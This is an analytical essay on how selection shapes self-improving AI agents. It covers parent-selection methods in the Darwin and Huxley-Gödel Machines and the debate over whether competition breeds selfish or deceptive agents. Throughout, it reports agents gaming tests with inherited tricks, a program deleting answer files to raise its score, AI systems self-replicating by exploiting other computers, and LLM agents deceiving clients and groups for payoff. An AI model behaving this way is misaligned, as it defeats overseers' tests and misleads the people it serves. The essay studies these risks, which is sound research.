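Here ν is the squared size of a typical mutation divided by the squared width of the peak, and d is the number of dimensions in which the type can vary. With ν = 0.05, a lineage reaches 80% of the peak's height if d is 2, but only about 11% if d is 20. A prompt can vary in far more than 20 dimensions, but a language model rewriting a prompt usually tries to preserve the prompt's meaning, so the formula's random mutations are probably a poor model of rewriting.

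*Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) examined how self-copying programs become more robust to errors. Vital parts of their code came to depend less on one another, until the effects of separate errors were, on average, independent. This often made the programs copy themselves more slowly.

### What would show the same effect in agents?

Stating an important rule several times might help it survive when a prompt is rewritten. If rewriting drops each mention independently with a probability of 20%, a rule stated once disappears from 20% of copies, and a rule stated three times from less than 1%. A line telling future editors to keep it could also survive rewriting well, even if it didn't help the agent do its work. But finding such text in an evolved prompt would not prove that it is there because it survives rewriting, since language models often repeat themselves anyway.

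A better test, following Wilke and colleagues, would be to evolve one set of populations under light rewriting and another under heavy rewriting, then have the winners compete under both. If sturdiness matters, the prompts from heavy rewriting should win when rewriting is heavy, even if they score lower at the start. An operator could also rewrite each evolved prompt a hundred times without selection and count how many copies keep its score. Deleting the filler and repeating the count would test whether filler protects a prompt.

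No experiment on language-model agents appears to have done this. The closest result comes from *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, in which small networks copied themselves with a high error rate. Lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, which the researchers interpret as survival of the flattest. But those networks changed through random errors, whereas a language model can repair a rewritten prompt that no longer makes sense. If such repairs are common, a prompt may gain little from being robust to errors.

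## Are the best performers also the best parents?

A coding agent that rewrites its own code solves the tasks that determine its score and, when the operator picks it as a parent, writes its successors. Operators usually choose parents by their scores, but the next generation also depends on how well those parents write successors.

Suppose one agent scores 60 and its successors average 58, while another scores 50 and its successors average 64. The two agents' mean score is 55. If the operator copies only the first agent, the selection term is +5, the transmission term is −2, and the new mean is 58. If the operator copies only the second, the selection term is −5, the transmission term is +14, and the new mean is 64.

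### Selecting for evolvability

The ability to produce improved descendants is called evolvability. In 1994 Lee Altenberg defined it as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that exist so far. He was studying genetic programming, where some blocks of code are more likely than others to improve a program when a random change inserts them. These blocks spread even though nobody scores them for this, because programs that have just improved leave more copies and tend to contain the blocks that improved them. Altenberg also expected that as a population matures, the blocks that spread may increasingly be those that do the least damage when inserted.

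Habits of AI agents could spread in the same indirect way. Suppose all agents score 60, and half of them study their failures before they edit their code. Each successor of these agents scores 2 points more than its parent, while the other agents' successors score the same as their parents. If the number of copies is proportional to score, the habit's share stays at 50% in the first round because all scores are equal. It rises to 50.8% in the second round and 80% by the tenth. In a small population, drift could eliminate the habit before its advantage became noticeable.

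### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents that score better on coding tasks are also better at writing successors, since rewriting their own code is a coding task.

They did not rely on this assumption completely. The system keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, which was about half of those it generated on SWE-bench. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, unless it already has a perfect score. Its chance is proportional to

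weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. A childless agent that solves 30% gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

After 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested three altered versions:

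| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all successors | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always copying the top scorer did worse on both benchmarks, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. This does not prove that weaker agents write better successors, because always copying the top scorer also makes the search less varied. The third row gives the assumption some support, because the system did better when evolved agents wrote the successors. Some of those agents had probably become better at writing successors as well as at solving tasks.

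### Scoring a lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, proposed choosing parents by the record of their whole lineage. Their target is an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP:

**CMP(a) = E[highest U in the lineage of a when the search ends]**

U is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves, and the lineage includes agent a itself. This form assumes that the operator can identify the best agent at the end. The general definition uses whichever agent the operator's final rule would pick. CMP also depends on how much of the search is left. When none is left, an agent's CMP depends only on what its lineage has already achieved.

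Nobody can observe CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

**estimated CMP = tasks solved by the whole lineage / tasks attempted by the whole lineage**

In the following family tree, A and B are children of the same first agent:

| Agent | Parent | Own record | Own score | Lineage record | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First agent | 12 of 20 | 60% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
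| A1 | A | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| B | First agent | 9 of 20 | 45% | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 12 of 20 | 60% | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| B2 | B | 13 of 20 | 65% | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| B3 | B1 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

A has the better score, but B has the better lineage.

To choose a parent, the system draws a random success rate for each agent from the distribution

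Beta(τ × (1 + lineage successes), τ × (1 + lineage failures))

and picks the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, favors strong lineages but gives lineages with few tests a chance. The number τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and rises, which makes the choice less random. If A and B were the only candidates, B would win almost nine times in ten at τ = 1 and about 95% of the time with half the budget left. If the draws used each agent's own record instead, A would win about four times in five. In the full tree, B3 would usually be drawn ahead of both.

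An agent with no copies has a lineage score equal to its own score, so the method can correct a misleading benchmark result only after the agent has been copied.

The system chooses which agent to test next in a similar way, but uses each agent's own record. Strong agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their lineage's average. If B3 had solved 56 of 80 tasks instead of 14 of 20, B's lineage score would rise from 60% to 64%. The extra tests bring the average closer to the score of the lineage's best member, which is what CMP measures.

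### How well does a lineage score predict?

Wang and colleagues examined the family trees after the searches ended. For each agent, they took the highest success rate among its descendants and compared it with the measure each method would have used to choose parents. Besides the Darwin Gödel Machine, they included SICA, an earlier system that always modifies the best performer so far. The weighted correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

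| Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.873 |
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.357 |

Better performers tended to have better descendants, but the relation was weak. The weighted correlations were 0.27 to 0.44 for agents' own scores and much higher, 0.78 and 0.63, for lineage scores.

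The researchers excluded the agent's own results and the entire branch containing its best descendant from each lineage score, so that the score did not include the outcome it was used to predict. The remaining score measures how well the agent's other branches did. But those results did not exist when the system first had to decide whether to copy the agent, whereas a benchmark score is available before the first copy.

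The best of many noisy scores also tends to be high by luck. If ten descendants each have a 50% chance of solving any task and take 20 tests, the highest score will average about 67%. With two descendants, it will average about 56%. Since the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more children to agents with high lineage scores, this effect could account for part of its higher correlations.

Wang and colleagues then compared the three systems directly, with the same starting agent and up to 800 tests each:

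| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Repeated errors after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The new system leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark. Its savings in computing time are much larger, but they come at least partly from running tests and rewrites in parallel. Because the new system also distributes its tests differently, the comparison does not show how much the lineage scores contributed.

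A larger run with 8,000 tests raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the exact CMP could implement a version of the Gödel machine. The proof depends on several assumptions:

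- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every rewrite uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

In this setting, the machine chooses only between an agent and its newest child. All later agents descend from the one it chooses, so the CMP of each option equals the expected final result of choosing it. The theorem gives no guarantee for the pooled success rate, which averages existing descendants instead of predicting the best future one.

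The repeatability assumption is reasonable for software tests in a sandbox, but the estimates can still be biased. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on randomly drawn tasks, so an agent that gets easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues noticed a related bias: because easy tasks finish sooner, many agents had perfect records after ten tests. This bias nearly disappeared only after about 50 tests. A search with 800 tests creates up to about 55 agents, so each may get as few as about 15 tests on average.

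### Evidence against simple rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested parents more directly. They used a coding benchmark and a banking benchmark, each with two kinds of agent scaffold. In each of the four combinations, they produced three successors from each of four evolved agents and measured how much the successors' average on held-out tasks exceeded the parent's own result. The highest-scoring agent did not give the largest improvement in any combination.

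The highest scorers may still have had successors that were average or better. Subtracting the parent's result puts high scorers at a disadvantage, because they have less room to improve and any good luck in their own tests reduces their measured improvement. In the example at the start of this section, an agent at 70 whose successors average 71 would be the best parent of the three but would show a much smaller improvement than the agent at 50.

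Choosing at random would pick the parent with the largest improvement 25% of the time. Existing rules based on scores would have picked it 17.5% and 8.8% of the time on the banking tasks, but 59.5% and 55.7% of the time on the coding tasks. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only four groups of parents. It cannot be because better coders wrote better successors, since the same procedure wrote all the successors.

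Lineage scores can mislead too, because a parent gets credit for its child's improvement, but its next child starts again from the parent's old code. *Organon* (2026) describes a run in which a system ranked each candidate by its own score or its best child's score, whichever was higher. This kept a parent with a result of 1.13 times the baseline ahead of a candidate with 2.85 times, and it produced the two worst results in the batch. The system then cut the weight of this lineage measure to 5%.

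### What later systems changed

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that performers and parents need different skills. It splits each agent's program into a part that solves tasks and a part that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The split matters most outside coding, where solving tasks and editing code have less in common.

Over 100 rounds, the median score for predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71. When the original rewriting part wrote every successor, the score stayed at 0. The starting score was 0 because answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

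Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original rewriting part produced a median improvement of zero, while the evolved ones produced substantial improvements. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred rewriting part rather than the part that solved tasks. The researchers chose which agents to transfer using a lineage measure, the largest gain any descendant had made over the agent, with less credit for gains that took more generations. In the main experiments, however, they chose parents by each agent's own score and number of children.

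*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the lineage scores of the Huxley-Gödel Machine but changes how agents write successors. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage, instead of studying one failure. With 200 tests for each system, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it reached 93.2%, compared with 77.9%. Liu and colleagues note that they had few independent runs, but the Polyglot gap is large. Since both systems choose parents in the same way, the gap suggests that improving how agents write successors can matter more than improving the choice of parents.

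Weng and colleagues' Group-Evolving Agents, in which parents learn from one another's records, did much better than the Darwin Gödel Machine without using a lineage score. Fu and colleagues replaced some of the testing with a language model that compares the code of two agents without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. Their system chooses parents using these comparisons, benchmark scores and how often an agent has already been a parent. It reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, while Wang and colleagues reported 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours. A lineage score is therefore not the only way to improve on the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time.

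### A lineage score is still a proxy

Pooling a lineage's results reduces the effect of luck but does not remove errors that the whole lineage shares. In the family tree above, suppose B uses a trick to pass the tests for three of its 20 tasks without doing the work, and all its descendants inherit it. Then 12 of the lineage's 48 successes are false. Its true success rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%, which is below the 50% of A's lineage.

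Increasing the number of tests from 20 to 80 reduces the typical error due to luck from about 11 percentage points to 5.5, but it doesn't remove the 15 points from the trick. A lineage score can favor agents whose descendants are good at finding such tricks, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to a single agent's score.

A lineage can also adapt to a benchmark without cheating. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents, groups and lineages are often selected on the same kind of task results, and that repeated selection on a fixed set of tasks may encourage adaptation to that set. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's Polyglot score by 27 points, but the same agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on a second coding benchmark and rose only from 41.7% to 43.3% on a third. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent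 gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on those two benchmarks, so such narrow gains are not inevitable.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that still uses lineage scores but also evolves the agents that judge the work. At set points in the search, the system replaces a judge if a challenger agrees more reliably with a fixed set of real examples. It then deletes every score the old judge gave and recalculates the lineage scores. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that this deletion was essential, because a new judge hardly changed the ranking when they kept the old scores.

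Their largest gains came in writing research papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from one of their evolved writers, compared with 21.8% for a writer evolved under a fixed judge with slightly less computing. One reviewer came from their own system, but the other three also accepted more of the first writer's papers. On mathematical proofs, their best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand, but it produced fewer proofs that earned full marks.

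Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs. They also acknowledge that the fixed examples, which keep the judges from drifting, limit the judges to what those examples can measure. If human reviewers tended to accept papers with impressive but irrelevant mathematics, a judge that matched their decisions more closely could select for such mathematics in every lineage it scored.

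## Does selection make AI agents selfish?

If a judge rewards impressive but irrelevant mathematics, an agent can score well by looking better than it is. Some researchers expect competition to spread agents that deceive people and seek power. Others reply that people decide which agents to copy and will choose obedient ones. Both arguments depend on who sets the spawning rule and which traits correlate with being copied under it.

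### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces that hand decisions over to AI agents will outcompete those that hold back. Once agents build their own successors, he argues, people lose influence over what those successors are like, and many generations can pass within minutes. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Cooperation evolves in some conditions, as it did in ants, but Hendrycks argues that AI development does not provide those conditions. If both claims hold, the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

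"Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, even without selfish intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, but the lions don't need to know this. An AI agent that takes over a person's job is often selfish in the same sense. Elsewhere in the paper, however, selfish agents are those with "no motivation to cooperate with humans".

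These two meanings lead to different predictions. If "selfish" only means spreading at someone's expense, a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers is selfish too. Selection can also do harm without any motive, as in the token market, where wrong answers spread although no agent knew about the charge. But to predict that agents will seek power or hide their failures, we also need to show that agents that do so leave more copies than others, or that copying itself produces such agents.

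In Hendrycks's example of how this could happen, a careless company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker rule has more options, so it should generally do better.

Whether a lawbreaking agent leaves more copies than a law-abiding one depends on the penalty. Suppose breaking the law earns an agent 25% more copies in a round, but the operator deletes every offender that auditors find. If auditors find a share q of the offenders, a lawbreaker leaves on average 1.25 × (1 − q) copies for each copy a law-abiding agent leaves. Lawbreakers therefore spread if q is below 20% and decline if it is above 20%. If the only penalty is a fine smaller than the profit, they spread even if auditors find all of them.

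### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. People choose which systems to copy, and they can select for docility and obedience, as they did with domestic animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs, whose owners usually put them down, or at least keep them from breeding, if they attack a person. But breeders selected some dogs for aggression toward other animals, so the outcome depends on what breeders want. An animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated.

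Boudry and Friederich explain why AI development differs from evolution in the wild using Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring with small, undirected changes. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when changes are made this way.

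That conclusion is too strong, because deliberate changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and do not remove the selection term. When a company borrows a feature from a successful rival, the feature spreads because the rival did well, just as configurations spread among users who imitate better-paid peers. Breeders affect the outcome mainly by deciding which traits covary with copying.

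Controlling which animals reproduce also doesn't automatically make them docile. Muir had no more control over his hens' reproduction than egg companies had over theirs, but he bred hens that killed each other far less often by scoring each family that shared a cage as a group.

This does not refute Boudry and Friederich, who claim only that competition need not favor selfish traits. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning reproduced without human supervision.

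### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, where programs competed for memory without a score, was an ecosystem. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three want people to have complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. They are concerned partly because AI could evolve quickly, since a system can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. The news site Stuff reports that they suggest a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and find code that provides them.

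In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers their arguments one by one. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose its coding benchmarks, and scores on them largely determine which agents become parents. He is right that people set the rule for choosing parents, but the designers did not choose the traits that raise the scores.

Müller and colleagues also doubt the comparison with farm animals. Breeding cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar did not make either harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make their systems harder to control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can often edit files and run programs. The evolved program that deleted the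 files with the correct answers was much simpler than a modern chess program, but it could access the files that determined its score.

Another dispute concerns openly released models, which anyone can copy and modify. Even if the original company selects for docility, others may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of independent breeders who produced different kinds of dogs, and expects such variety to make it less likely that one selfish type takes over. That is plausible for traits that only some users want, but a trait that leads to more copies under almost every user's criteria will still spread. Hendrycks suggests that merely appearing useful could be such a trait.

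Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI select for systems that escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Similarly, programs in Avida evolved not to reproduce during a test that removed fast reproducers. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, but expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions the large animals that humans wiped out as an exception, but argues that feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI.

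### What breeders cannot see

Boudry published a shorter version of his objections in *PNAS*. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

An agent that fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If the operator then uses its copies for a million tasks, they will fail dangerously in about 100 of them. A flawed agent that passes every test gets the same score as a safe one, so selection doesn't act against the flaw. The flaw can still spread by drift or by hitchhiking with a useful trait.

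In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders selected on visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though he admits that doing the same with AI is "not without risk". The comparison doesn't answer the objection, because a rare flaw in one dog can't do catastrophic harm, while a flaw in one AI agent may be repeated across thousands of copies.

Boudry also questions whether language models deceive at all. In biology, a deceiver reproduces more because of the deception, as a moth with misleading wing patterns does. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. But in a population with a spawning rule, an agent's future copies can depend on that. If its score includes a judge's ratings, a misleading report that raises the rating also raises the expected number of copies. The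 agent then has the same kind of stake as the moth, whether or not it has any intentions.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. But if such copies kept spreading on their own, no operator would set the spawning rule, and the number of copies would depend on how well a system found computers and avoided removal. Both sides agree this would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

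Müller and colleagues want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that such precaution can ignore the harm of going without a technology, and gives nuclear energy as an example.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems enforceable. They would have regulators check a system for five things:

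- the ability to replicate or create new instances on its own
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and pass to later versions
- ways of changing these, such as rewriting or merging
- selection, for example through benchmarks, engagement or survival
- access to browsers, cloud resources, robots or other parts of the outside world

The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the middle three, so these properties alone don't make a system dangerous. Regulators would also need to know which traits covary with copying. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want from developers would help, because the Price equation requires the same information. Their proposed limits include a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, a requirement that developers be able to revoke agent variants, and shutdown tests. Most of these are rules without numerical thresholds, despite the paper's title.

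### Does competition reward deception?

According to Boudry, a truly Darwinian case of deception would require deceptiveness to be heritable and deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. The two best-known experiments on competition and deception don't test this directly, because neither copies or removes agents.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content.

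| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after text feedback | Llama, before and after text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
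| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly by small amounts. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell while the posts became more popular. El and Zou highlight a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in their detailed results these figures come from different versions of the training.

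The audiences saw only the messages, so they could easily reward false claims. But it is unclear how much the false claims helped. With the simpler training, Qwen's pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons against the untrained model's, while misrepresentation rose by 57%. Some of that rise may have come from training itself rather than from the audiences' choices. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

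*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revised their own instructions. Pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had accurate information about its abilities, costs and limits, while the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o also served as an auditor with access to the truth. After one session, an agent reviewed the result and rewrote its instructions once.

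The following averages cover all six models, when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with deceptive content | 48% | 63% |

Most of the deception was present from the start. It increased as the agents began to win, but that does not prove that it helped them. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns and the smallest increase in contracts won. When Ying and colleagues gave unrevised agents explicit permission to deceive, the average share of deceptive turns rose from 48% to 67%, but the share of contracts won rose only from 6% to 7%.

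Other agents received guidance to revise their strategies toward honesty or deception. With honesty guidance, Gemini won every contract, but it made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance, though it concentrated them in fewer turns. Its wins therefore can't clearly be credited to honesty. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a deception-guided strategy and 67% with an honesty-guided one. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations, but they tested only nine.

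They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't spread. A single round of self-revision can't show this, because the test would require adding a few honest newcomers to a population of deceivers.

### When honest and deceptive agents compete

Two other studies do model selection among types of agents, although nobody actually copied or removed any. The researchers measured how well each type did against the others, then used replicator dynamics to calculate which types would spread:

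change in a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

In a population where payoff determines the number of copies, the right-hand side is the covariance between copying and belonging to that type. The calculation assumes exact copying and ignores drift.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. Some agents were instructed only to maximize their payoff, some had to do so without deception or exploitation, and some could deceive where it helped. In a game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximizers replaced both other types.

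The other game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. A fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on which types were common at the start. Simple strategies that return cooperation for cooperation may explain why the cooperative type could persist.

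*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with Gemma 3 agents that could exchange messages. Prompts made the agents neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The game reversed an agent's choice in one round out of ten on average, so its partner could not tell a reversed choice from a deliberate betrayal.

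With messages, the benevolent type took over in 70% of the calculations, each using a different random resample of the games, and the deceptive type died out. If all three types start with equal shares, the reported payoffs average 1.97 points a round for benevolent agents, 1.91 for neutral agents and 1.59 for deceptive agents. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate and so lost their partners' trust. Without messages, a neutral population was the most likely stable outcome, but a deceptive one was stable in 26% of the calculations.

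The benevolent agents won because they were honest rather than especially generous. They kept every promise to cooperate, but they cooperated in only about a third of rounds, even when they could send messages.

Deceptive agents did much better in a game with a shared resource. Groups of four chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that reduced the harvest. Only agents that harvested received apples, so cleaning helped the group at the cleaner's expense. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report these average payoffs per round when agents could send messages:

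| Group | Payoff of the single agent | Payoff of each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 10.75 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | 8.38 |

The deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner could respond to a lie by refusing to cooperate, but here the others could not exclude a liar from the harvest. Simulated users in large groups had a similar problem, and selfish attitudes spread among them. Messages made the problem worse. Without them, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points and each of the others earned 2.14.

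Copying agents according to their individual payoffs would clearly favor the deceptive ones in mixed groups, though this experiment did not include replicator dynamics. Scoring whole groups might not help either. When agents could exchange messages, the groups without a deceptive agent cleaned more than necessary and left apples unharvested, so their total harvests were lower. An operator who copied the groups with the largest harvests would have copied those that contained deceptive agents.
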